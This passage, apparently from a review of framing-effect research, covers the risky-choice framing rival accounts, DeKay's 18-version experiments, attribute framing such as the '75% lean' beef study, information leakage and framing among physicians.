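Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, assumes that people choose using the simplest summary that separates the options, called the gist. In the gain frame, the certain program becomes "some people will be saved" and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or no one will be saved". Saving some people is better than saving no one, so people choose the certain program. In the loss frame, the certain program becomes "some people will die" and the gamble becomes "some people will die or no one will die", which favors the gamble. The numbers matter only if the gist does not settle the choice.

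The explicated valence account, which Tombu and Mandel proposed in 2015, is simpler still. Under this account, people notice whether the description of each option is good, bad or mixed. The gamble is mixed in both frames. The certain program is purely good in the gain frame, which makes it more attractive than the gamble, and purely bad in the loss frame, which makes it less attractive.

Kühberger and Gradl asked people to evaluate each option on its own instead of choosing between two. According to Kühberger, framing changed evaluations of the certain option but had little effect on evaluations of the risky one. This fits the explicated valence account well, because the description of the certain option changes from good to bad while that of the risky option stays mixed. The result is harder to explain by a shift in the reference point, which should make the gamble look worse in the loss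 frame too.

### Deleting half of the gamble

The accounts make different predictions if the experimenter deletes part of the gamble. The gamble's zero part is "no one will be saved" in the gain frame and "nobody will die" in the loss frame. Its nonzero part is the chance that all 600 people will be saved in the gain frame, and the chance that all 600 will die in the loss frame.

Under prospect theory, deleting the zero part of the gamble should make no difference, because an outcome of zero adds no value. The gamble is still worth 92.8 in the gain frame. Under fuzzy-trace theory, both options in the gain frame now reduce to "some people will be saved", so the framing effect should disappear. The explicated valence account also predicts no effect, since both options are purely good in the gain frame and purely bad in the loss frame. The lower-bounding hypothesis predicts no effect either,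 because a gamble read as "at least a 1/3 chance" benefits from the same vagueness as the certain program.

Prospect theory predicts a larger effect when the nonzero part of the gamble is deleted, because a gamble with only zero outcomes is worth nothing. The certain program is then far better in the gain frame and far worse in the loss frame. Fuzzy-trace theory also predicts a larger effect, because only the contrast between "some" and "none" remains. The other two accounts predict a larger effect if the size of the difference between options matters, and no change if people notice only which option is better.

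| Change to the usual text | Prospect theory | Fuzzy-trace theory | Explicated valence and lower-bounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the gamble's zero part | same effect | no effect | no effect |
| Delete the gamble's nonzero part | larger effect | larger effect | larger or same effect |
| Complete the certain option | unclear, or same effect | no effect | no effect |

Kühberger and Tanner ran the deletion tests in 2010 with 558 people and four environmental problems, including one about a disease in fish. Zhou and colleagues summarize the results:

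| Description of the gamble | Chose the gamble, gain frame | Chose the gamble, loss frame | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 30% | 61% | 31 |
| Zero part deleted | 52% | 48% | −4 |
| Nonzero part deleted | 23% | 78% | 55 |

Zhou and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China and confirmed the main findings. They found the same pattern in two more experiments, each with about 900 people, in which they varied the probabilities and made one option better than the other on average. So the result does not depend on a particular country or on the usual one-third probability.

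The deletions are strong evidence against the simple prospect-theory explanation, in which the words "no one will be saved" have zero value. A defender of the theory could reply that people do not treat zero as neutral, for which Kühberger cites evidence. If "no one will be saved" feels bad, removing it would make the gamble more attractive in the gain frame, which is what happened. But this reply requires dropping the assumption that produced the original prediction, and it makes the theory similar to its rivals.

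Deletion tests are much less useful for choosing among those rivals. They are critical tests only against prospect theory, although fuzzy-trace theorists have called them critical without that limit. DeKay shows that the simplest versions of the explicated valence account and the lower-bounding hypothesis make the same predictions for every combination of complete and incomplete options in this kind of problem.

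### The older finding that completion removes the effect

The rival accounts also share the prediction that framing has no effect when the text states both outcomes of both options. According to fuzzy-trace theory, the several contrasts between the options cancel out; according to the explicated valence account, both options mix good and bad outcomes; and according to the lower-bounding hypothesis, no ambiguity remains.

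For about 25 years, the evidence mostly supported them. DeKay cites eight papers published between 1995 and 2022, including two of his own, for the claim that complete descriptions typically eliminate the effect. Other changes to the descriptions could reverse it. If the certain program is described only as "400 people will not be saved" in the gain frame and "200 people will not die" in the loss frame, more people gamble in the gain frame, because it now states only the bad half of the certain outcome.

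In Druckman's 2001 paper *Evaluating framing effects*, the certain program in the disease problem read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die." Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappeared but says the reason is unclear. The wording states both outcomes and also combines both frames, "saved" and "die", so either feature could explain the result.

A text that uses both frames also has no second version to compare it with, so it can't be used to measure a framing gap. It can only show which option people prefer without a one-sided frame. Kühberger takes Druckman's result as preliminary evidence that people are divided about evenly between the two options.

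To test whether stating both outcomes removes the framing effect, an experimenter has to describe both outcomes in the terms of the original frame. In the gain frame, the certain program should read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", and in the loss frame "200 people will not die and 400 people will die". Both versions state what happens to all 600 people, but the first refers only to saving and the second only to dying.

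### All 18 combinations

The older experiments had covered only a small part of the possible comparisons. Each of the two options can be described by its good outcome, its bad outcome or both, which makes nine versions of the problem in each frame. Any gain version can be compared with any loss version, giving 81 possible framing effects. Dou and DeKay (2019), in *Is the Risky-Choice Framing Effect an Artifact of Mismatched Options?*, noted that an influential review by Broniatowski and Reyna had results for seven of them.

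In most of the 81 comparisons, the frames differ in two ways. The standard disease problem changes the verb from "saved" to "die" and also switches the stated outcome of the certain program from the good one to the bad one. DeKay and Dou call such comparisons mismatched. In a matched comparison, both frames state the same outcomes and only the verb changes.

DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested all 18 versions with 906 online participants and 521 students. Much of the variation in people's choices was explained by which halves the text stated, but a considerable framing effect remained after accounting for this. Even complete descriptions produced an effect about half as large as the standard one. This last result is uncertain because only 59 online participants and 38 students saw complete descriptions, and the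 effect was not significant among the students, according to DeKay and Dou's poster, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*.

DeKay himself doubted the result and repeated the experiment in 2024. He recruited 1,943 Americans online through a service that matched them to census figures for gender, race, region and income. He excluded 246 people whose responses looked fraudulent, hurried, very slow, incomplete or inconsistent, which left 1,697. People over 60 were somewhat underrepresented, and people with a bachelor's degree were overrepresented, making up 48% of the sample compared with 35% of American adults.

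Each participant saw one of the 18 versions, used for four problems: a disease threatening 3,000 people, a drought threatening 24,000 acres of crops, a $15,000 investment and a wildfire threatening 7,200 animals. The chance of the good outcome ranged from one in four to one in two. In the first experiment, DeKay and Dou had always listed the certain option first, which can enlarge the framing effect. This time DeKay randomized the order. He also assigned far more people to versions with complete descriptions, and 477 of them remained in the final sample.

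The table gives the percentage of choices in which participants took the gamble. Each row is a matched comparison.

| Certain option states | Gamble states | Gain frame | Loss frame | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good half | good half | 36.7% | 52.2% | 16 |
| both | good half | 43.9% | 64.2% | 20 |
| bad half | good half | 62.0% | 82.3% | 20 |
| good half | both | 23.8% | 25.5% | 2 |
| both | both | 25.0% | 34.9% | 10 |
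| bad half | both | 35.2% | 47.5% | 12 |
| good half | bad half | 11.3% | 20.7% | 9 |
| both | bad half | 17.9% | 28.3% | 10 |
| bad half | bad half | 20.9% | 29.6% | 9 |

The standard framing effect is the difference between two rows. In the gain frame, the description of the certain option gives only its good outcome, while the description of the gamble gives both outcomes, and 23.8% of choices were for the gamble. In the loss frame, the description of the certain option gives only its bad outcome, the gamble's again gives both, and 47.5% of choices were for the gamble. The gap of 23.7 points is a little below the roughly 29 points in Many Labs 1, but the odds ratio converts to a d of about 0.59, almost the same as in that project.

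With complete descriptions, people chose the gamble 25.0% of the time in the gain frame and 34.9% in the loss frame. The 9.9-point gap was statistically significant (p < .001), with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 15 points. By the same conversion, d is about 0.26. The gap was significant in three of the four problems and in both orders of the options.

Stating both outcomes therefore removed more than half of the standard gap, but not all of it. The remaining effect is harder to justify than the original because the complete texts state what happens to everyone at risk, so readers don't have to guess an unstated outcome. Someone whose choice changes from one text to the other violates description invariance, unless the speaker's choice between "saved" and "die" itself gives the listener information, an explanation called information leakage.

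The complete versions produced neither a reversal nor the even split that Kühberger inferred from Druckman's experiment. Even in the loss frame, about two thirds of choices were for the certain option. At least in these four problems, people who saw both outcomes tended to choose the certain option, and the wording changed how many did so.

All nine matched gaps were in the usual direction, averaging about 12 points, and seven were statistically significant. Choices also depended heavily on which half of the outcome the text stated, even within a single frame. In the loss frame, with the gamble fully described, 25.5% gambled when the certain option was "200 people do not die", compared with 47.5% when it was "400 people die". This difference was almost as large as the standard framing effect, although the verb and the facts were the same.

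The deletion tests gave much the same results as before. With the zero part of the gamble missing, 36.7% gambled in the gain frame and 29.6% in the loss frame, a small difference that runs opposite to the usual framing effect and could be due to chance. With the nonzero part missing, 11.3% gambled in the gain frame and 82.3% in the loss frame, a gap of 71 points. An experimenter can therefore make the framing effect disappear or become very large, without changing the facts, by choosing which part of the gamble to omit.

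Stating both outcomes of the certain option reduced gambling in the loss frame from 47.5% to 34.9% but barely changed it in the gain frame, where it rose from 23.8% to 25.0%. Learning that 200 people will not die seems to have made the certain option more acceptable, while learning that 400 will not be saved did little to make it less acceptable. This difference may be due to chance, because only 118 people saw the two standard versions. If it is real, accounts that rely on the option's good and bad halves do not explain it, because they predict that the two additions will have equal and opposite effects.

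The entry in FORRT's online replication atlas, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, lists only this replication of the 2024 experiment. DeKay co-authored both studies, which used nearly the same materials. The new sample makes a statistical fluke very unlikely, but an independent team using different problems would better test whether the effect is general.

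### Why earlier experiments may have missed it

The most likely reason is that the earlier experiments were too small. According to DeKay, they typically had fewer than 100 people choosing between complete options. Suppose 100 people each make one choice, 50 per frame, and the true percentages are 25% and 35%. Such an experiment would find a statistically significant gap only about one time in five. An experiment would need about 660 people to find one four times in five.

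If the true gap is ten points, we should therefore expect a string of nonsignificant results from small experiments. Researchers mistakenly took "not significant" to mean "eliminated". They had reason to, because the leading theories predicted no effect and the standard effect was large enough to detect in samples of the same size.

DeKay also considers differences in participants and materials. None of the studies in Broniatowski and Reyna's review used online samples, and most earlier experiments with complete descriptions took place outside the United States. Some tasks were very different from the disease problem. In one, participants watched videos of balls rolling down tracks. These differences could matter, but they are needed as an explanation only if a large experiment elsewhere finds a gap close to zero.

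### A repair made after the results

Before running the replication, DeKay chose several versions of the three rival accounts to test as explanations of the results. The most successful version in the 2024 experiment scores each option using the explicated valence account. An option gets +1 if its description contains only the good half, −1 if it contains only the bad half and 0 if it contains both. The gamble's predicted attractiveness is its score minus the certain option's score. In the standard problem, this is −1 in the gain frame and +1 in the loss frame.

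The score predicted choices well, and each additional point multiplied the odds of gambling by about 2.4. But it is 0 for complete descriptions in both frames, so it cannot explain why the frames still differed. None of the other planned versions removed this leftover effect.

DeKay then proposed the rescaled valence account, a new version that starts from a small difference between the two bad halves in the gain frame. The certain option includes "400 people will not be saved", while the gamble includes a chance that "no people will be saved". The original scoring gives both the same negative score. Kühberger and Tanner had suggested that the first sounds better than the second, which seems right, since the first implies that some people will be saved. In the loss frame, "200 people will not die" should likewise sound less good than "no people will die".

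To allow for this, DeKay changed the certain option's score V, which is +1, 0 or −1, and left the gamble's score alone:

- gain frame: f × V + (1 − f)
- loss frame: f × V − (1 − f)

The negated half becomes less extreme if f is below 1 and doesn't change if f is 1. DeKay estimated f at 0.61. With both outcomes stated, the certain option then scores +0.39 in the gain frame and −0.39 in the loss frame, while the gamble scores 0 in both, so the certain option is slightly better than the gamble in the gain frame and slightly worse in the loss frame. This implies a framing effect 39% as large as the standard one. The observed effect, measured in percentage points, was 42% as large.

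The close match is weaker evidence than it looks because DeKay estimated f from the same choices that the account was supposed to explain. He did not preregister this version, and he left a separate effect of frame out of the calculation because he wanted that effect to be zero. Unsurprisingly, the leftover effect became small and nonsignificant. The term 1 − f is added in one frame and subtracted in the other, so it works much like a framing effect included in the score.

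The account can be tested because it uses the same f to explain both the leftover effect and how much the certain option's description matters compared with the gamble's. DeKay also fitted a model in which these could vary freely, and the certain option's description had 0.60/1.14, or about 53%, of the influence of the gamble's. If f were 0.53, the leftover difference between frames should be 2 × (1.14 − 0.60) = 1.08 in log odds. The model's estimate was 0.79. The predicted and estimated differences therefore agree in direction and roughly in size, and an f of 0.61 is a compromise between the values that the two effects imply.

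When DeKay compared the models without a separate effect of frame, the rescaled account fitted much better than all the others, but it was then the only one that could produce a framing effect from complete descriptions. Once every model could include a separate effect of frame, the free version of the lower-bounding hypothesis fitted just as well. However, that version works only if people respond more to ambiguity in the gamble than in the certain option, and Mandel found that they read numbers as minimums less often in incomplete gambles.

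The rescaled account also outperformed the other versions of the valence account and of fuzzy-trace theory in the two samples from the 2024 experiment. It removed the leftover effect there even with f fixed at 0.61, which shows that the estimate does not just fit the noise in one sample. But DeKay already knew that those samples contained a leftover effect when he designed the account, and the samples used nearly the same texts.

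Perhaps no single account is right. Kühberger reports that Huizenga and colleagues put four models of risky-choice framing into mathematical form, tested them against each other, and found that a hybrid of several models best fitted most people's choices. A shift in the reference point could explain part of the gap that remains with complete descriptions, and the good and bad halves of the descriptions could explain the changes that prospect theory cannot.

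Rewording the gamble could test the rescaled account more directly. "No people will be saved" would become "600 people will not be saved", and "no people will die" would become "600 people will not die", so that both options used the same kind of negation. If people soften the negation equally in each option, the two adjustments cancel out and the framing gap for complete descriptions should disappear. If the gap remained, softer negations in the certain option would not be enough to explain it. DeKay warns that negations may behave differently inside a gamble, so this result would not refute every form of the account.

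## Ground beef and other single attributes

Unlike the disease problem, attribute framing tasks involve no gamble and usually no choice. People read a description of one thing, such as a package of meat, and rate it. Attitudes to risk therefore can't explain why the wording changes these ratings.

### The beef experiment

In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth (1988) asked consumers to rate the taste, greasiness, quality and leanness of ground beef, which was described to some as "75% lean" and to others as "25% fat". Those who read "75% lean" gave more favorable ratings. The study built on a 1985 experiment in which people said they were more likely to buy ground beef if its description gave the percentage of lean meat instead of the percentage of fat.

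The 1988 study added a taste test. Some participants were given only the label, while others also ate a sample, which was the same beef for everyone. Tasting reduced the gap between the two labels but did not remove it. Whether people learned the label before or after eating made no difference.

The label probably affected how people judged the meat afterwards rather than what they tasted. If reading "25% fat" had made the meat taste greasier, the label should have mattered more to people who read it before tasting, but it did not. This is weak evidence, though, because tasting had already reduced the label's effect, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the two groups.

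Levin and Gaeth explained the smaller gap with an averaging model. In this model, a person combines several pieces of information, each with a value s (how good it makes the beef seem) and a weight w (how much it counts). With an initial impression (0), a label (1) and a taste (2), the rating is

rating = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂).

Only the value of the label differs between the two groups, so the gap between their ratings is

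gap = w₁ × (value of "75% lean" − value of "25% fat") / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂).

Tasting adds w₂ to the bottom of the fraction and nothing to the top, so the gap shrinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "75% lean" is worth 6 on a seven-point scale and "25% fat" is worth 2. The initial impression and the label each have a weight of 1, and tasting has a weight of 2. The gap is then 4/2 = 2 points without tasting and 4/4 = 1 point with it. The gap shrinks by the same amount whether the beef tastes good or bad. If people added information instead of averaging it, tasting would raise or lower both ratings equally and leave the gap unchanged.

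The model also implies that a label matters more to people who care about the attribute. Braun, Gaeth and Levin (1997), in *Framing Effects with Differential Impact*, tested this by having participants taste chocolate that came in a realistic package labeled either "20% fat" or "80% fat-free". The label affected only women's ratings, and fat content was particularly salient to the women in the experiment. This fits the model if women gave the label more weight. But the model would have fit just as well if the label had affected only men's ratings, because men could then have been assigned the larger weight. A difference between the sexes in a single experiment may also be due to chance.

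According to Kühberger, a 2023 paper by Poor and Isaac also found that attribute framing effects shrink or disappear when people can try the product. A label should therefore influence people most when they know little else about what they are rating.

### Why "lean" sounds better than "fat"

The averaging model assumes that "75% lean" has a higher value than "25% fat" without explaining why. According to the association account, which Kühberger says most researchers favor, the difference comes from what the words bring to mind. "Lean" makes people think of health and quality, while "fat" makes them think of grease and weight gain. These thoughts affect how people judge the meat, even though both labels describe the same composition. Levin and colleagues called this process valence-based encoding in their 1998 paper on the three types of framing, where valence means whether something is good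 or bad.

Levin (1987), in *Associative effects of information framing*, found that people had more favorable associations with a purchase of ground beef when the description used "percent lean" than when it used "percent fat". He suggested that the label affects people's judgments and decisions through these associations.

Wording affects people's judgments even when the number stays the same, so framing effects don't require a difference like the one between 75 and 25. In *Information framing effects in social and personal decisions*, Levin, Schnittjer and Thee (1988) described a new medical treatment as having either a "50% success rate" or a "50% failure rate". People who read about success rated the treatment as more effective and were more willing to recommend it, even to their immediate family. However, a reader could still take 50% to mean "at least 50%", as some people do in the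 disease problem.

Levin showed that the label changes people's associations, and other experiments show that it changes their ratings, but these results don't establish that the associations cause the ratings. Someone who has already decided that the beef is poor may list unpleasant associations for that reason. To show which comes first, an experimenter would have to change people's associations while keeping the label the same.

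Research on query theory comes closer to doing this. The theory supposes that people decide by looking for reasons for one side at a time, and that the reasons they find first make later ones harder to think of. In this account, a frame affects choices by changing which side people consider first. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) combines the results of 27 papers. Frames affected the order of people's thoughts (d = 0.34). When experimenters changed the order themselves, the effect of the frame on choices fell from d = 0.92 to d = 0.39.

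This is good evidence that the order of people's thoughts causes part of some framing effects. But the papers covered risky choices, choices between earlier and later rewards, and decisions involving several attributes. It seems plausible that a single label on meat works similarly, but these experiments do not test that. Since d was still 0.39 after the change, thought order is probably not the whole explanation even for the decisions they covered.

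### How well attribute framing replicates

Many researchers have found that people rate things more favorably when they read the positive wording. For example, Levin, Gaeth and colleagues found strong and almost identical attribute framing effects in the United States and Australia (*How positive and negative frames influence the decisions of persons*, 2001). Kühberger's impression from the literature was that the effect is "robust and reliable", but he was not aware of any meta-analysis.

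Freling, Vincent and Henard (2014), in *When not to accentuate the positive*, analyzed 107 published articles on attribute framing. They mainly examined when the effect is strongest, using construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near events concretely. Framing had the most influence when descriptions roughly followed the same pattern. Because the analysis used published articles, it shares whatever publication bias they have.

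Experiments published from 1997 to 2003 give a rough idea of the average effect size. Thirty estimates of attribute framing averaged d = 0.26 when weighted by precision and about d = 0.40 when weighted equally, so the larger experiments tended to find smaller effects. This is a common sign of publication bias, although the larger experiments may also have used weaker wordings. The 87 estimates of risky-choice framing from the same years showed no such drop, averaging d = 0.44 when weighted by precision and d = 0.40 when weighted equally.

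Individual estimates for attribute framing ranged from −0.60 to 2.03, and about a quarter went in the unexpected direction. With so much variation, the average is a poor guide to any particular case, and looking at specific outcomes is more useful.

Dolgopolova, Li and colleagues combined 25 studies of food products. The framing effect was large for attitudes (d = 0.82) but close to zero for intentions (d = 0.05). A favorable label may make people like a food more without making them much more likely to buy it, since buying also depends on price and habit. But different studies may have measured the two outcomes, and those studies may have differed in other ways. The 1985 beef experiment did find an effect on how likely people said they were to buy the meat.

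Dolgopolova and colleagues defined attribute framing broadly, to include harm and benefit as well as fat and lean. Statements about a food's benefits and its harms often report different facts, which makes the comparison emphasis framing. If many of the studies used such pairs, the average of 0.82 overstates the effect of equivalent wordings.

**Side effects.** Patients who expect a side effect are more likely to report it, even after taking a pill with no active ingredient. Researchers call this a nocebo effect. A doctor might reduce it without withholding information by saying that 70% of patients will not get a headache, rather than that 30% will. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* (Barnes, Faasse and colleagues, 2019) identified four experiments that tested this kind of wording.

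| Treatment | People per wording (positive, negative) | Result of the positive wording | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccine, given to patients with respiratory or heart disease | 148, 144 | Fewer side effects and less absence from work over three days | 0.19 |
| Placebo described as a well-known tablet | 102, 101 | 32.4% blamed the tablet for a symptom, compared with 46.5% | 0.11 |
| Placebo described as an anxiety drug | 36, 39 | Fewer symptoms after 15 minutes, no difference after 24 hours | 0.24 |
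| Sham brain stimulation | 48, 51 | No significant difference in headaches | 0.09 |

Barnes and colleagues conclude that three of the four experiments show small reductions in side effects. The correlations of 0.11 to 0.24 correspond to d values of about 0.2 to 0.5. The fourth experiment had about 50 people per wording, which gave it roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, so its result is compatible with the others.

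The experiment with the well-known tablet did not use equivalent wordings. One leaflet called headache an "uncommon side effect" that 80% of people would not get, while the other called it "very common" and said it would affect more than 1 in 10. For some experiments, the table gives only the largest of several effects, which makes the results look a little stronger than they were. The flu vaccine experiment is the most convincing of the four because it was the largest and its patients received a real treatment.

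**Medicines.** *The effect of attribute framing on beliefs and attitudes* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments that found much larger effects. Each had 375 American participants, who read about one allergy medicine, either a well-known brand or a generic. They were told that the US Food and Drug Administration had announced clinical trial results. In the positive version, the medicine reduced symptoms for 74% of people, and in the negative version, it did not reduce symptoms for 26%.

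In the first experiment, attitudes toward the medicine averaged 8.13 out of 10 with positive wording and 6.10 with negative wording (d of about 1.4). Ratings of its effectiveness averaged 7.16 and 4.74 (d of about 1.3). In the second experiment, a scale combining the two measures averaged 7.70 and 6.19 (d of about 0.9). Wording mattered far more than brand, which changed attitudes by only 0.4 points in the first experiment. The researchers had predicted that generics would benefit more from positive wording because people know them less well, but found no sign of this in either experiment.

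This effect is surprisingly large. The researchers chose their sample size by assuming an effect equivalent to d = 0.34, based on Barnes and colleagues' review, but the effect in their first experiment was about four times as large.

Part of the explanation may be that some people misread the negative wording. A hurried reader could see "no reduction" and "26%" and conclude that the medicine helps only 26% of people. Ratings varied much more with the negative wording than with the positive wording, as one would expect if only some people misread it.

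The researchers included a memory check, which 93% of participants passed in the first experiment. They asked what percentage of people had reduced symptoms, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the percentage in the text. But in the negative version, the text gave 26%, which is the wrong answer to that question. If they scored the check as they describe, a participant who had misunderstood the text could have passed. The experiments are good evidence for the direction of the effect, but the effect sizes may partly reflect participants' confusion.

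There is less replication evidence for attribute framing than for the disease problem. No project on the scale of Many Labs 1 appears to have repeated the beef experiment or any other attribute framing task. There is also no standard task that most researchers use, so there is no typical effect size comparable to the 25 to 30 points one can expect in the disease problem. For a new attribute, one can be fairly confident that the positive wording will get better ratings, but the effect could be anything from barely detectable to more than a standard deviation.

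### What the choice of words reveals

The association account makes the effect look like a mistake, in which a pleasant word makes people think better of the same meat. In 2003, the psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson proposed a more charitable explanation, called information leakage. If a speaker's choice between "75% lean" and "25% fat" depends on something the listener doesn't know, the listener can learn about it from the wording.

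McKenzie and Nelson tested the idea with a cup filled to the halfway line. People tended to call the cup "half full" if it had been empty before and "half empty" if it had been full. Listeners inferred from "half empty" that the cup had probably been full, even though both phrases describe the same amount of water. The researchers found the same pattern when people described the results of a medical treatment by how many patients survive or die.

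Shlomi Sher and McKenzie extended this work in 2006 with real cups. Participants started with a full cup and an empty one, and poured water from the first into the second until both were at the halfway mark. The experimenter then asked for either the "half full" cup or the "half empty" cup. When asked for the half-empty cup, participants tended to pick the one that had started out full. So people use the difference in meaning between the two phrases even without being asked to draw inferences.

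Sher and McKenzie distinguished logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is, and information equivalent if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. "Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent but not information equivalent.

A numerical example shows why the listener's inference is sound. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose you can't see the cup and think it equally likely that it began full or empty. From experience, you know how people talk about cups at the halfway line:

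| | Chance of saying "half empty" | Chance of saying "half full" |
|---|---|---|
| **Cup began full** | 70% | 30% |
| **Cup began empty** | 20% | 80% |

A speaker now says "half empty". By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability on new evidence, the chance that the cup began full is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35/0.45 ≈ 78%.

If the speaker had said "half full", the chance that the cup began full would be 0.15/0.55, or about 27%. The wording should therefore change your estimate from 50% to either 78% or 27%, and ignoring it would be a mistake. The ratio between the two chances in a column determines how much the odds change. A speaker is 3.5 times as likely to say "half empty" if the cup began full as if it began empty, so hearing it multiplies the odds by 3.5.

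The same reasoning could apply to beef. Speakers seem to mention whichever part is larger than it was at the start or than they expected. If so, someone who says "25% fat" probably thinks 25% is a lot of fat for ground beef, and someone who says "75% lean" probably thinks the meat is fairly lean. A shopper who doesn't know how much fat ground beef usually contains would learn something useful from either description. Similarly, someone who says a treatment has a "50% failure rate" probably expected it to fail less often.

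Information leakage can also explain why tasting reduced the effect in Levin and Gaeth's experiment. A person who has eaten the beef has less need to guess its quality from someone's choice of words. Both explanations predict this result, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. They could both be true, since "fat" may have unpleasant associations partly because people have often heard the word from speakers who were complaining.

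### When the wording justifies a different judgment

The cup experiments show that wording can carry information, but not that every framing effect is a reasonable response to that information. Whether an effect is reasonable depends on how the speaker chose the words and what the listener concludes from them.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the speaker says "half empty" or "half full". The chance of each wording is then 50% whatever the cup's history, so the ratio is 1. Hearing "half empty" should leave your estimate at 50%, where it started. Framing experiments usually work this way because the experimenter assigns the wording at random. Participants could learn nothing from the beef's label about the meat beyond its composition.

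However, participants in these experiments don't usually know that the wording was randomly assigned. They may assume that someone chose the words for the usual reasons, which is sensible in everyday life, and so reach a wrong conclusion through sound reasoning. Random assignment therefore shows that the wording caused the difference in ratings, but it cannot show that participants were irrational.

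A listener who is unsure whether the speaker chose the wording freely should make a smaller adjustment. Suppose you think the speaker was equally likely to have chosen freely or flipped a coin. The chance of "half empty" is then 60% if the cup began full (halfway between 70% and 50%) and 35% if it began empty (halfway between 20% and 50%). Hearing "half empty" should raise your estimate that the cup began full from 50% to about 63%, instead of the 78% you would reach if you were sure the speaker chose freely.

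Persuasion creates a similar problem. A butcher who wants to sell meat will write "75% lean" on the package whether the meat is leaner or fattier than usual. If all butchers do this, the ratio is again 1 and shoppers learn nothing about the meat from the choice of wording. A shopper who thinks better of the beef because of that wording has made a mistake and, unlike a participant in an experiment, has every reason to know how the words were likely chosen. A label of "25% fat" would be more informative because it goes against the butcher's interest.

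Wording can be informative even when the speaker is trying to persuade you. Suppose a friend who knows a lot about meat, and has nothing to sell, describes a package as 25% fat to put you off buying it. Her wording reflects her opinion of the meat, and that opinion is evidence about its quality. The wording stops being evidence when the speaker would have chosen it whatever the facts were.

Even when a speaker chooses the wording honestly and freely, listeners can infer from it only things the statement leaves open. "25% fat" may suggest that other beef has less fat, but it gives no reason to think that this beef has more than 25%. In the flu vaccine experiment that Barnes and colleagues describe, patients in both groups overestimated their risk of side effects compared with the figures they had received, though those who read about the people who would not have side effects came closer.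 Patients might have reasons to distrust the figures or to feel more vulnerable than average, but leakage about how the vaccine compares with others would not justify a higher estimate of a risk that the text had already stated.

The allergy medicine experiments are a harder case. Participants thought they were reading an announcement from a regulator, which has no product to sell. If a regulator chooses to announce that a medicine does nothing for 26% of people, readers could reasonably suspect that other medicines do better. That suspicion could justify a somewhat lower opinion of the medicine. But the text also gave the trial result, and a 26% failure rate means the medicine worked for 74% of people, so it is much less clear that the suspicion could justify a drop of 2.4 points on a ten-point effectiveness scale.

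An experimenter could separate the two explanations by tossing a coin in front of participants to decide which label they read. If information leakage is the whole explanation, participants who understand the procedure should give the same ratings under both labels. If "fat" brings unpleasant things to mind, the gap should remain, even though the choice of label gives those participants no information that would justify it.

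## Doctors, judges and philosophers

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students, shoppers or online workers. Doctors, judges and moral philosophers make judgments for a living, and their training is supposed to help them focus on the facts of a case rather than its wording. If it does, framing should affect them less.

### Surgery or radiation

McNeil, Pauker and Sox reported the best-known medical experiment in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1982). They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many of 100 patients would be alive at each stage, and others how many would have died.

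| | Surgery: alive (dead) | Radiation: alive (dead) |
|---|---|---|
| **After the treatment** | 90 (10) | 100 (0) |
| **After one year** | 68 (32) | 77 (23) |
| **After five years** | 34 (66) | 22 (78) |

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) report in *Constructive Decision Theory* that 18% chose radiation in the survival frame and 44% in the mortality frame. This 26-point gap converts to a d of about 0.7, close to modern estimates for the disease problem.

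All three groups, including the physicians, found surgery more attractive in the survival frame. Tversky and Kahneman wrote of the experiment in 1986 that the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients. Popular retellings often give separate figures for physicians. For example, *Puzzle*, a page on a statistics teaching site, gives figures of 84% choosing surgery in the survival frame and 50% in the mortality frame. But it names no study and includes only the one-month results, so its figures may be unreliable.

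More people chose surgery when they read about survival, even though surgery carries the immediate risk of death. Caution about gains would predict the opposite, and *Numbers do not add up* (2021), a later study of the same problem, calls this the reverse of the classical framing effect. The simplest explanation is probably that "10 die" makes the main drawback of surgery sound worse than "90 live" does, much as "25% fat" makes beef sound worse than "75% lean". If so, McNeil's experiment is more like attribute framing than the disease problem, and the agreement between its effect size and the disease problem's is a coincidence.

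The physicians in this experiment were also imagining themselves as patients, whereas doctors at work mostly advise other people. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, Peng, He and colleagues (2013) tested whether the role matters by giving 404 first-year medical students in China a similar choice between surgery and radiation. Surgery killed half of the patients at once but left 40% alive after five years, compared with 20% for radiation. Students answered on a scale from 1 (confidently choosing radiation) to 6 (confidently choosing surgery).

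| | Survival frame | Mortality frame | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing for themselves** | 2.64 | 2.28 | about 0.25 |
| **Advising a patient** | 3.41 | 2.16 | about 0.9 |

The framing effect was significant only when the students gave advice, not when they chose for themselves. Peng and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the two roles differed significantly, but their averages and standard deviations imply that they did (p of about .01). The researchers picked first-year students because they knew about as much medicine as patients do, so the experiment tests the effect of being an adviser, not of medical training. It doesn't show whether doctors are also swayed more by framing when advising than when choosing for themselves, which would be worrying.

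*Human decision-making in medicine* describes a test in which practicing physicians chose treatments for two groups of patients. The physicians showed a typical framing effect when the patients had hemophilia but none when the patients were intravenous drug users. Students had answered similarly in an earlier experiment by Levin and Chapman, so the physicians' training made little visible difference. Their view of the patients may have influenced whether the framing affected their choices.

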